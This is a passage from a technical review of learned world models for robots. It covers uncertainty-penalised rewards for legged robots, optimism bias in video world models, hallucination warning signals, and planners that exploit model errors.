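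Suppose that at one step the heads predict forward speeds of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 metres per second, and at a later step 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 both times, so the reward formula scores both steps the same, but the standard deviation rises from about 0.006 to about 0.28. RWM-U turns the spread across all the predicted numbers into a single u and subtracts λu from the reward, so the second step earns less. Singh (2026), who reproduced the model in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, notes that the RWM-U paper defines u as a variance but the released code computes a standard deviation. RWM-U's first author confirmed that the team intended the standard deviation.

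Li and colleagues train the model on its own predictions, eight steps in a row. Training it one step at a time would not prepare it for this use, because its inputs would all be recorded states. Singh tested this choice on ten recorded episodes, holding each out once. After 368 steps, a model trained one step at a time had 5.9 times the error of one trained on its own predictions. The model trained one step at a time was slightly better at predicting the next step, so a developer who checked only that would have picked the wrong model.

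To train a policy, the program starts 4,096 imagined robots from recorded states and runs each for 100 steps, or two seconds. It then computes the penalised rewards and updates the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. The program repeats this for up to 2,500 rounds, for a total of up to about a billion imagined steps, or about 237 days of walking, in a model fitted to 33 hours of data.

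### Too little penalty and too much

With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed when Li and colleagues tested them outside it. The robots collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2.0 or above, they stood still or shuffled. At 1.0, the imagined reward rose steadily, the disagreement stayed low and the robots walked. The team saw the same pattern on the physical ANYmal and G1 with λ at 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0, though they describe those trials only in words and videos, without scores.

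So the useful range of λ is narrower than a factor of four, and finding it requires tests outside the model, as with the temperature in the Doom experiment. If λ is too large, the robot stands still and some test time is lost, but if it is too small, the robot exploits errors in its model and may fall over. This is a reason to start with a large λ and lower it.

In simulation, Li and colleagues compared the full method with the same training without the penalty, using four kinds of recordings. Leaving out the penalty did little harm for a robot arm that only had to reach a target pose, as long as the recordings covered the task well, but it led to falls and collisions for both walking robots. Recordings from all stages of a policy's training gave the best results, though recordings from a finished expert did about as well.

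In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) repeated the penalty experiment in simulation with their own 6 million steps of ANYmal data. The gap between imagined and simulated reward shrank as λ rose, which supports the original finding. But a small gap is a weak measure of success, because a stronger penalty also lowered the imagined reward, and a robot that stands still in both the model and the simulator has almost no gap.

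Zymla and colleagues also used disagreement to stop rollouts early while training the world model. This matched the accuracy of fixed 32-step rollouts with 72 per cent fewer steps. The model was just as accurate when they replayed the same sequence of rollout lengths without using the uncertainty, so the gain came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them. It made no clear difference to the policies.

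### Scores on the real ANYmal

For the hardware test, Li and colleagues trained policies on about a million recorded steps and varied the share that came from the real robot. They collected the real data by having ANYmal walk at randomly chosen speeds, while a program rejected any command that would have taken it outside a safety boundary.

| Training | Simulated steps | Real steps | Score on the real robot |
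|---|---|---|---|
| RWM-U with penalty | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| RWM-U with penalty | 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| RWM-U with penalty | 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| RWM-U with penalty | 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| Policy that recorded the data | – | – | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| Policy trained directly in a tuned simulator | – | – | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

The best mixture clearly beats the policy that made the recordings. Its lead over ordinary simulator training is 0.03, no larger than its own spread. With simulated data alone, the world model does worse than the simulator (0.82 against 0.88). A team with a well-tuned simulator therefore gains only by adding real data, and the gain is small.

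Scores fall steeply when real steps make up more than a fifth of the data. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the real recordings, especially a lack of failures, because the robot walked under a competent policy inside a safe area. This is plausible, but every added real step also replaced a simulated one, so the drop may come from losing simulated data. They also report in their appendix that the whole real recording was about 200,000 steps, roughly an hour, and don't explain the 400,000 and 600,000 real steps in the lower rows.

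The table has no row for a policy trained without the penalty, and there are no scores for the G1. The evidence that the penalty itself matters on hardware comes from the description of behaviour at λ = 0.2.

### What outside tests found in 2026

In a reproduction, Singh tested whether the disagreement u reliably indicates the model's error. It mostly ranks predictions correctly by the size of their error. In 100-step rollouts of the released model, the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.90. That figure is inflated because both grow along any rollout, but a correlation of 0.42 remained after Singh held the rollout and the number of steps fixed.

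The size of u is far too small. A correct standard deviation would cover 68 per cent of outcomes, whereas the heads' disagreement covered 4.6 per cent at 100 steps. To reach 68 per cent, Singh had to multiply it by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after a hundred. One cause is that the heads share a recurrent network, so that 89 per cent of each ensemble member's parameters are identical to every other member's. The heads can disagree only about what this shared network passes on. Five separately trained models were about twice as well calibrated, and still overconfident. Another cause is that the evaluation code feeds all the heads their common average, which stops them drifting apart. When each head continued from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33 per cent. (The released code for policy training moves each imagined robot with a single head, a variant Singh did not test.)

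Tuning λ can correct u when it underestimates the error by a constant factor, but not when that factor grows along the rollout. However, MOPO's argument only requires u to cover the error of the next step, not the accumulated drift. The growing underestimate is therefore mainly a problem for anyone using u to judge how far an imagined rollout has drifted from what a real robot would do.

A penalty based on MOPO's original u, the standard deviation that a network predicts for its own output, would have had almost no effect here. In RWM-U, this standard deviation shrinks towards zero during training because the loss is lowest at zero. Singh found it to be 1,827 times smaller than the model's one-step prediction error.

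In a companion paper, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), Singh trained policies and tested them in a separate physics simulator. The ETH team had released 200 seconds of simulated walking in which the robot never falls. Singh built three world models from most of this recording, without an ensemble or a penalty. Policies trained in these models earned imagined returns of 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the released RWM-U model. In the physics simulator, however, the policies from Singh's models fell in every episode, while the RWM-U policy fell in one out of ten. The three models had no examples of falls to learn from, and had predicted a fall in at most 0.2 per cent of imagined episodes.

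The penalty did not fix this. Singh rebuilt the model with five heads on the same recording and trained two policies. One stood still and the other fell every time. With 6 million more varied steps, imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to one. The heads in these newer models disagreed two to four times as much as in the released one, so at the same λ the penalty for each step of walking exceeded its reward, and the policy scored best by ending the episode immediately. MOReL guards against this by giving a low reward for ending a rollout. Singh attributes part of the failure to wrong scaling and too little training in the new models, but a λ of 1.0 evidently can't be carried over from one trained model to another.

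Better predictions did not guarantee better policies either. Singh briefly fine-tuned 18 copies of the released model on data from the test simulator. All 18 then predicted more accurately than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that could not walk. Singh also took a policy already known to walk and ran it inside each copy. The results tracked the final walking scores much more closely than prediction accuracy did, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. However, this check may only measure how much a copy differs from the original model, and it requires already having a good policy.

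These results come from one researcher, who used a laptop, a hand-built simulator and a fifth of the original number of policy updates. Even the policies trained in the released model fell in 37 per cent of episodes in the main test, so the failures are not evidence of what the ETH team could achieve with its full data.

### What carries over to cameras and grippers

The penalised reward is not specific to walking robots. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (2020) had already used an ensemble penalty with camera images, on four simulated tasks and one manipulation task with a real robot. Li and colleagues describe their work as the first successful use of offline model-based reinforcement learning on physical hardware, but that claim is too broad given the earlier result. Their narrower claim, about long penalised rollouts on walking robots, is easier to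 defend.

The older system measures disagreement between compressed features because estimating uncertainty in pixels takes an enormous amount of computation. Disagreement between pixels is also a poor signal of the errors that matter. ANYmal's state has only 45 numbers, and nearly everything the model can get wrong in them matters for walking. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, over 4,000 times as many. If a slipping part changes one per cent of the pixels, averaging over the image divides the heads' disagreement about the slip by a hundred, and harmless differences in shadows or background texture can outweigh it.

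Video world models would also need far more computing. The released RWM-U has two million parameters, and the ETH team trains such a model in about an hour on one graphics card. If a video world model produced ten frames a second on one processor, a billion steps would take more than three years, and five separate models would take five times the computing. Manipulation may need far fewer steps, but probably not few enough to make an ensemble of video generators routine. Adding several heads to one large video network would take less computing, but would probably reproduce the weakness Singh measured, because the heads' predictions can't differ over something the shared network has missed. Developers of video models have tried other ways to estimate uncertainty, which a later section covers.

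Contact is also harder to predict for a gripper than for a walking robot. In these recordings, ANYmal's feet repeatedly touch flat ground. A gripper handles parts with different shapes, weights and surfaces, and an error of a few millimetres can make it miss. Joint angles and torques give only some of the information needed to predict this contact. The part's position has to come from the camera, so the model must predict how the part moves as well as how the robot does.

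Work on walking robots has mostly avoided that problem. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts policies in a learned model that still predicts the robot's physical states. *Terrain-Grounded Imagination* (2026) notes that earlier work on legged robots used world models to train blind policies. It adds stairs and stepping stones by looking up the exact terrain instead of having the network predict what the robot would see. A warehouse robot reaching into a bin of mixed goods has no exact map to look up.

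The need for data that covers failures may be the lesson that transfers most directly to manipulation. Recordings of successful grasps contain as little information about dropped parts as Singh's 200 seconds of data did about falls, and an ensemble trained only on successes can agree on the wrong outcome. Dropping a plastic part costs much less than letting a humanoid fall, so developers can record failures deliberately. They can also keep collecting data after deployment. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) pretrains a world model on recordings from a real robot, then updates it with data the robot gathers while planning with the model.

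## Why video models predict success for actions that fail

Most recordings of robot arms show the arm succeeding, because people who collect demonstrations want good ones and dataset builders often filter out the few failures. A video world model trained on such data has thousands of examples in which a gripper closes on a cup and the cup rises, but hardly any in which the cup stays on the table.

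*MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for measuring a model's predictions and uses the term "optimism bias" for the tendency to predict success for actions that fail in reality. A planner's search tends to find these errors.

### A strong prior and a weak response to the action

Their hypothesis is that a model trained mostly on successes behaves as if it multiplied two factors:

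p(video | first image, actions) ∝ prior(video | first image) × residual(video | first image, actions)

The prior is how likely each video is given the scene alone, and the residual adjusts that likelihood for the actions. The formula only describes how the whole model might behave, and no network contains these two parts.

Suppose, for example, that 95 per cent of the recordings that begin with a gripper above a cup end with the cup on a shelf. A planner considers a plan that opens the gripper halfway to the shelf, and the residual favours videos of a falling cup by four to one. The odds of success are then 95 × 1 to 5 × 4, or 95 to 20, so the model still predicts success 83 per cent of the time. The residual would have to favour failure by 19 to one to make the two outcomes equally likely.

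If the residual favours success by four to one for a good plan, the model predicts success 99 per cent of the time. The good plan still ranks first, but its lead is only 16 percentage points when it should be close to 100, so other errors in the model can more easily reverse the ranking. If the residual is flat, the model predicts the same success rate for every plan.

The formal definition of optimism bias is an average over actions that fail:

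optimism bias = E[Y(predicted video) | Y(real video) = 0]

Y is 1 if a video shows the task succeeding and 0 otherwise. The bias ranges from 0, when the model predicts failure for every failing action, to 1, when it predicts success for all of them. Yang and colleagues report one minus the bias, which they call failure preservation.

### Six ways to spoil a good action

Each test starts with a successful manipulation, such as a GR-1 humanoid robot putting an apple in a crate. Yang and colleagues keep the first image and change the commands in one of six ways.

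| Change | Effect on the commands | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | Halves the hand commands from 40% of the clip onward | The object slips |
| Early release | Cuts the hand commands to 2% of their size between 40% and 80% of the clip | The object falls in mid-air |
| Carry slip | Runs the hand a quarter of the clip ahead of the arm | The hand opens before the arm arrives |
| Contact oscillation | Shakes both arms through three cycles during contact | No stable grasp forms |
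| Wrist tilt | Bends the wrists by 0.8 radians, or 46 degrees | The hand grasps at the wrong angle |
| Overshoot | Enlarges the arm's movement by 30% during the approach | The hand misses the object |

The study covered 12 model configurations. Six take joint commands as input. The other six take written instructions, so the researchers turned each change into a sentence, such as one about a robot that grips an apple with a force of only 0.1 newtons.

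A vision-language model, which reads images and text, scored the results. It compared seven late frames of the video for the spoiled action with the same frames of the video for the good action. If most pairs looked the same, the test counted as a case of optimism bias. Human annotators checked this judge and those for the benchmark's other tests by making 16,704 decisions about 906 generated videos. The optimism judge's decisions matched theirs 88 per cent of the time.

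In one example, the instruction given to Wan 2.2, a general video generator, described a robot that reaches for a milk carton, tries to lift it and fails. In the generated video, the robot lifts the carton cleanly. The carton keeps its shape and colour in all 16 frames that the judge examined, so the video would have passed an image-quality check.

### Results for the twelve configurations

In this table, "GR1" marks models with extra training on recordings of the GR-1 robot. DreamDojo and Cosmos are robot world models, and the others are general video generators. Higher is better for every score.

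| Model | Input | Normal tasks completed in the video (%) | Object consistency | Failure preservation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 14 | 21.3 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 92 | 43.3 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 18 | 38.7 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 92 | 53.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Commands | 68 | 30.5 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 54 | 30.3 | 15.4 |
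| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76 | 10.3 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 58 | 51.7 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 92 | 65.2 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96 | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| WanX | Text | 70 | 77.2 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100 | 85.7 | 35.9 |

A model that generates good videos may still predict failures poorly. Kling completed every normal task and kept objects consistent, but its videos preserved only about a third of the failures. Extra training on GR-1 recordings raised the 2B DreamDojo model's completion of normal tasks from 14 to 92 per cent but lowered the share of failures it preserved from 48.7 to 23.1 per cent, as the hypothesis predicts.

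Larger models were no better at preserving failures. Failure preservation fell from 48.7 to 12.8 per cent between the 2B and 14B versions of DreamDojo, and from 23.1 to 12.8 per cent between those of DreamDojo-GR1. It hardly changed for Cosmos-GR1. Nearly all the scores in the last column are multiples of 1/39, which suggests that each model was tested on about 39 clips. If so, the change amounts to about one clip for Cosmos-GR1 and four for DreamDojo-GR1. The results are therefore only weak evidence that increasing model size makes the bias worse.

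The judge checks whether the videos look the same, not whether the task succeeds, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a model predicted success. The 14B DreamDojo model without GR-1 training completes only 18 per cent of normal tasks, so it is very unlikely to show success in 87 per cent of the spoiled ones. Its videos probably fail in much the same way whatever the action. This insensitivity to the action is still a serious fault in a world model, but it is different from predicting success too often. Wan 2.1 may have the opposite problem. In one example, its video shows failure even for the good action, so there is no success for the spoiled-action video to repeat.

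Results from text and joint commands aren't directly comparable either, because a written instruction often names the failure, while a model given joint commands has to infer it from numbers. The 14B Cosmos-GR1 model preserved twice as many failures with text as with commands. But some written instructions don't describe a failure. The one for a tilted wrist ends with the robot placing the apple in the crate, so a model that followed it faithfully would be counted as biased. In the human check, the judge also missed two thirds of the biased clips from Happy Horse, so that model's score is probably too favourable.

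A pilot study with human annotators does not settle these doubts, because the paper reports its results inconsistently. Happy Horse's bias rate is 62.1 per cent in the text and 35.7 per cent in the accompanying table.

### Adding the missing failures

If the bias comes from a lack of failures in the training data, adding failures should reduce it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *World Models Dream of Success*, using released models without changing their design. To produce failures, they applied MiraBench's six changes to successful demonstrations at several strengths, ran each altered action in a simulator or on a real arm, and labelled it by its outcome.

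Xu and colleagues' main test set comes from the Goal suite of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks, and 1,196 of its 1,680 altered actions succeeded. In MiraBench, Yang and colleagues assumed that every change guarantees failure and did not run the altered actions. Some of the predictions that MiraBench counts as optimistic may therefore be correct, although Xu and colleagues' success rate doesn't carry over because they used a different robot and changes of varying strength.

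The model in the LIBERO test outputs a value for how well the task will go. Xu and colleagues counted a failing action as optimistic if its value was above 0.5.

| LIBERO-Goal | Further training on the official data | Training with spoiled demonstrations added |
|---|---|---|
| Failing actions rated as successes | 80% | 30% |
| Average value of successful actions minus that of failing ones | 0.003 | 0.282 |
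| Successful actions rated as failures | 31% | 38% |

The first result in the second row shows the deeper fault, which is that before the repair the model gave successful and failing actions practically the same value. A planner could not have used these values to choose between them. The repair made the values informative but also caused more false alarms. Three further training runs reduced optimism less, and in the worst of them the model still rated 43 per cent of failing actions as successes.

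A low optimism rate is not useful by itself. On LIBERO's suite of long tasks, the same model rated only 2.5 per cent of failing actions as successes, but it also rated 99 per cent of successful actions as failures. The added failures all came from the Goal suite. They did not help on the long tasks, but they somewhat improved the ranking of actions on the Spatial and Object suites.

Xu and colleagues compared the model's predicted images with recordings of a physical Franka arm succeeding and failing to move a cup. When the model was further trained on successes alone, its predictions for 27 of 30 failing actions were closer to the recorded success than to the failure. Adding spoiled demonstrations to the training reduced this to 10 of 30 for one trained model and 12 of 30 for another.

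The kind of failure also matters. With equal numbers of failures and equal training, spoiled demonstrations opened a gap of 0.124 between the values of successful and failing actions, while fresh failures by a policy produced a gap of only 0.014. Xu and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that ordinary data contain one action for each starting scene. A model can then fit every outcome from the scene alone. When the same scene appears with two actions and two outcomes, only the action can account for the difference. (*WorldGuide* (2026) trains on both kinds of failure, and a later section returns to learning from a policy's own failures.)

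Failed attempts cannot replace successful ones in the training data, however. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) trains world models on 62,000 simulated grasps, many of them deliberately made to go wrong. Adding cases in which the gripper closes without securing the object reduced the error in predicting the object's motion by 18 per cent for such contacts. Successful grasps remained the best training data for predicting that a held object stays in the hand.

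*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) provides some evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that a model cannot predict failure if the last stage of its training included no failures. The paper describes a video world model whose final training used only successful demonstrations, but which still generated realistic failures, such as an arm that stops short of its target. The paper shows examples but does not report a failure rate, so the model may still be biased toward success.

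### Hallucination where data are thin

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) gives a broader explanation. It attributes hallucinations, which are predictions that look plausible but differ from what would really happen, to having too little training data on a situation or action, whether or not it involves failure.

Hansen and Wang assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games, and trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks. In this model, an encoder compresses each frame into a code, a dynamics model predicts the next code from the action, and a decoder turns codes back into images. They distinguish three kinds of hallucination.

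In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one before any prediction is made. Given a new maze, they may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. The dynamics model then predicts movement through the wrong maze.

Action-marginalised hallucination means that the dynamics model largely ignores the action. Hansen and Wang test for it by shuffling the actions among examples, and they count the actions as ignored if the prediction error rises by less than 10 per cent. This is the same fault as the weak residual in MiraBench's formula.

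Scene-diverging hallucination appears over longer rollouts, when errors accumulate until the model predicts an impossible event. In Pong, for instance, the ball may jump back into play after a player scores.

### Three warning signals

Hansen and Wang derive three warning signals from the model itself. None of them needs an ensemble. In these formulas, z is the predicted code for the next frame:

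round-trip residual = ‖z − Encode(Decode(z))‖

flow instability = average of ‖xₖ₊₁ − xₖ‖ over the later refinement steps

seed variance = variance of z over several runs with different random noise

The round-trip residual measures how much a code changes when the decoder turns it into an image and the encoder compresses that image again. A code for a scene unlike the training data tends to change more. Flow instability measures how much the dynamics model's estimate of the finished code changes as the model refines random noise in steps. The estimate at step k is xₖ, and large changes late in the process suggest that the prediction is unreliable. Seed variance measures how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. It is the closest to ensemble disagreement, which compares the predictions of separately trained networks.

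All three signals rise when a lot is moving, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each one by m, the typical change in the code from one frame to the next.

On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the prediction error. The next table gives the probability, aggregated by task, that a signal is higher for a hallucinating case than for a sound one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

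| Signal | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Motion alone (m) | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance from recorded examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |

For diverging scenes, the signals are hardly better than motion alone. This is probably because Hansen and Wang count a rollout as diverging when it is no more accurate than repeating the last frame. That baseline is hard to beat when little moves, and dividing by m raises the signals in those same scenes. Some of the correlation of 0.80 may have the same cause, since it uses the same baseline. The results for ignored actions are more convincing because the signals outperform motion by a larger margin.

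The correlation also pools sequences from 200 tasks, some much harder to predict than others, but a planner needs a signal that ranks plans within a single task. These signals may be weaker when measured within one task, since Singh's correlation for the walking robot fell by more than half after a similar correction.

### Repair with fifty trajectories per task

If the coverage explanation is right, better data should reduce hallucination without a larger model. Hansen and Wang first changed only how often training used each recording, so that it sampled every task equally. Previously, the 20 longest tasks had supplied 26 per cent of all frames and the 20 shortest only 0.7 per cent. After the change, the model's predictions were more accurate and depended more on the actions.

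They then tried ten tasks that were absent from the training data. For each task, they collected 50 trajectories in several ways and fine-tuned the whole model. These trajectories are "real" only in that they come from the original simulators rather than the world model, and no physical robot was used.

One method uses the warning signal to collect data where the model is likely to be wrong. A planner searches for actions with a high round-trip residual, then carries them out and records the results. Liu and colleagues' driving agent reversed the usual penalty in the same way. In this table, the planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random moves without a model score 0.118. Accuracy is the gain in decibels over repeating the last frame.

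| Data for the new tasks | Accuracy of rollouts (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Robot idle | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions with a high warning signal | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.390 |

With fifty trajectories chosen by the signal, planning achieved about 90 per cent of the score reached with expert or human data. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so small differences between scores are unreliable.

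Adding data from random actions made the predictions far more accurate but planning slightly worse. Hansen and Wang point out that a planner mostly needs accurate predictions near the goal, which random actions seldom reach. The training data therefore has to cover the situations that matter for the task, and average accuracy does not measure whether it does.

Much of the initial error came from encoding and decoding images. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the dynamics model on random actions, accuracy stayed at −11.3 decibels. Retraining the encoder and decoder as well raised it to +2.7 decibels. An encoder and decoder from Wan 2.1, trained on far more images, reproduced the new scenes well without retraining.

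### Missing failures or missing coverage

The two explanations overlap, because failed grasps are one of the situations that the training data rarely covers. Both imply that a thousand more successful demonstrations of a familiar task will do little to improve predictions of failure, and that a larger network trained on the same recordings will still predict success for actions that fail.

The evidence on model size is consistent with this but not decisive. Hansen and Wang trained only one size of model, so their evidence comes from changing the data. *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored five video models on objects that appear, vanish, drift or jump without cause (lower is better). On GR-1 recordings, the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos Predict2 came first (0.396) and the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 came last (0.518). On recordings of a two-armed kitchen robot, Cosmos Predict2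 came last (0.699), behind the 13-billion-parameter HunyuanVideo (0.596). Khose and colleagues conclude that specialised training helps on familiar material and hurts elsewhere, which fits the coverage explanation. But the models differ in data as well as size, and a larger model trained on more varied video could still do better.

The explanations call for different data. If the problem is coverage, the developer should record whatever the model predicts worst, which a warning signal can help identify. If the problem is missing failures, the developer should take a working demonstration, spoil it at a known point and record both outcomes from the same start. Xu and colleagues' comparison favours these paired recordings for robot arms, because policy failures also added coverage but barely taught the model to separate good actions from bad ones. Hansen and Wang's results show that paired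 recordings can't solve the whole problem, since perceptual hallucination occurs even when nothing goes wrong with the task.

The two explanations also differ on whether the model's errors can be detected. Thin coverage should make predictions unstable, while a strong prior for success could make them stable but wrong. If every random seed produces a video of the robot lifting the milk carton, seed variance is low, and the image is familiar enough that the round-trip residual is low too. Hansen and Wang's results for ignored actions suggest that these signals can detect some such cases, but they did not test actions chosen to fail.

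*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) distinguishes predicted states that are impossible under any action, such as an agent inside a wall, from states that are possible but not after the action the robot took. The lifted carton is of the second kind. The paper's detector checks only whether the next state is reachable from the present one. It rated a wrong prediction as more suspect than a correct one 80 per cent of the time in one simulated navigation task and 69 per cent in another. In the first task, a check of whether the action explained the predicted change did no better than chance. Such a check might work better for a gripper, because a prediction that the object is still held is plainly inconsistent with a command to open the hand. Whichever check a developer chooses must also remain reliable when a planner searches through thousands of plans for high scores.

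## When longer planning makes the plan worse

A planner that searches for longer has more chances to find a good plan, but also more chances to find an error in its world model. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested which effect is stronger. After every round of the planner's search, they ran its current plan in a simulator and compared the result with the world model's prediction. They did not test any plans on a physical robot.

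An adversarial example is an input optimised to fool a neural network. To illustrate this, Tian and colleagues adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. A planner does much the same when it adjusts a robot's actions until the world model predicts success.

### How the cross-entropy method searches

The usual planner for latent world models is the cross-entropy method (CEM). In the Wall task, CEM must move an agent through a door in a wall to reach a goal in another room. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts the features that a pretrained image network would extract from future camera frames. It takes actions in blocks of five, and a plan has five blocks, or 25 actions.

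The planner receives an image of the goal. The cost of a plan is the distance between the features predicted at its end and the features of the goal image:

cost = ‖predicted final features − goal features‖²

CEM then searches for a plan with a low cost.

1. Start with a bell curve for every number in the plan, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
2. Draw 300 plans at random from these curves.
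3. Run each plan through the world model and compute its cost.
4. Keep the 30 plans with the lowest costs.
5. Give each bell curve the mean and spread of those 30 plans.
6. Repeat from step 2 until 30 iterations are complete, then return the means as the final plan.

One search evaluates 9,000 plans, but after a few iterations, nearly all the new ones are variations on one plan. If the model's errors make some of the 30 plans the search keeps look better than they are, the next 300 will cluster around those plans.

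### Problems solved and then lost

On Wall, the share of problems that the plan solves rises to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then falls to 0.39 after 30, and to 0.28 when Tian and colleagues let the search run for 60. The predicted cost keeps falling throughout, but the true cost, which they computed with the same formula from the frame the simulator reached, rises after iteration 11. In one case the model predicts that the agent reaches the goal, but in the simulator the agent ends up on the wrong side of the wall.

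They also compared the predicted gap in cost between pairs of candidate plans with the true gap. On average, 85 per cent of the predicted gap was real at iteration 10, but only 44 per cent at iteration 20. This drop is expected from the selection arithmetic. Early candidates differ a lot in quality, so the model's predictions can separate good ones from bad ones. Later candidates are much alike, so the planner's choice depends mostly on the model's errors.

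There were 148 Wall problems. For 122 of them, CEM had a working plan after at least one iteration, but its final plan failed on 64 of those, leaving 58 solved. Tian and colleagues call the share of problems lost in this way the adversarial rate:

adversarial rate = solved at some iteration but failed by the final plan / solved at some iteration

For Wall, the share is 64 of 122, or 52 per cent. The measure is a little harsh, because it counts a plan that worked for a single iteration by luck as a solution the planner later lost. CEM had working plans for about 83 problems at its best iteration, so stopping there would have saved about 25 problems, not 64. But luck doesn't explain why the planner dropped working plans, because on each of the 61 Wall problems where Tian and colleagues could compare the working plan with the failed one, the model predicted a lower cost for the failed plan.

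They repeated the test with other world models, tasks and planners. MPPI (model predictive path integral control) also samples many plans, but averages them, giving more weight to those with low predicted costs. LeWM and JEPA-WM are latent world models like DINO-WM. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Reacher uses an arm with two joints, and TwoRoom and PointMaze are navigation tasks.

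| Task | Planner | World model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved at some iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
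| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Longer planning therefore does harm in some settings but not in others, even with the same kind of model and the same planner. When it plans for longer, DINO-WM with CEM fails on half of the Wall problems it had solved, but on none of those it had solved in PushT or PointMaze. Those two tests had only about 50 problems each, so a true loss rate of up to about 6 per cent could easily have produced no losses. On Cube, overall success falls only slightly, from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64, because the planner solves new problems while it loses others.

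### Why the failing plans are hard to spot

Forbidding actions larger than any in the training data helped on Wall but not on Cube. On Wall, clipping the actions in this way raised success from 0.39 to 0.52 and cut the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 per cent. On Cube, the adversarial rate stayed at 16 per cent and success fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61. Only 3 per cent of the actions on Cube were outside the training range before clipping, and the model's errors came from mispredicting the combined effect of actions that were individually within that range.

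Tian and colleagues then looked for a score that would identify a failing plan before anyone carried it out. They took problems that CEM had already solved and tested how well each score separated later plans that still worked from those that failed. In the table, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
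| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

None of these would be much use as an alarm, although Hansen and Wang's warning signals tracked prediction errors well on held-out recordings, as did ensemble disagreement in several earlier experiments. The actions in those recordings were chosen without the model, so they expose its errors largely by chance. A planner instead chooses actions that the model predicts will end close to the goal image. That image is a real picture of a scene like those in the training data, so the predicted ending of a bad plan resembles the training data too. On Wall, the predicted endings of all but one of the failing plans were as close to the training data as a real frame is.

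Even a good alarm misses some errors, and the search can still find them. Suppose the planner searches 10,000 bad plans and rejects the 99 per cent that the alarm catches, leaving 100. If the model's errors are as large for these as for the rejected plans, the planner in the box-lifting example will still choose one of them over the good plan about seven times in eight.

Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, also conclude that a low predicted distance to the goal isn't enough evidence that a plan works. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. The harmful gaps are those where the model underestimates the cost, and average prediction error on recorded data doesn't limit their size once the planner moves outside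 that data. Tian and colleagues saw a small instance of this on TwoRoom, where a correction to the released model cut its validation error from 0.066 to 0.012 but the adversarial rate rose from 7 to 10 per cent.

Tian and colleagues did not test Hansen and Wang's signals, which might do better than the scores in the table because CEM does not optimise them directly. However, these signals also depend on the predictions of the model that the planner is exploiting.

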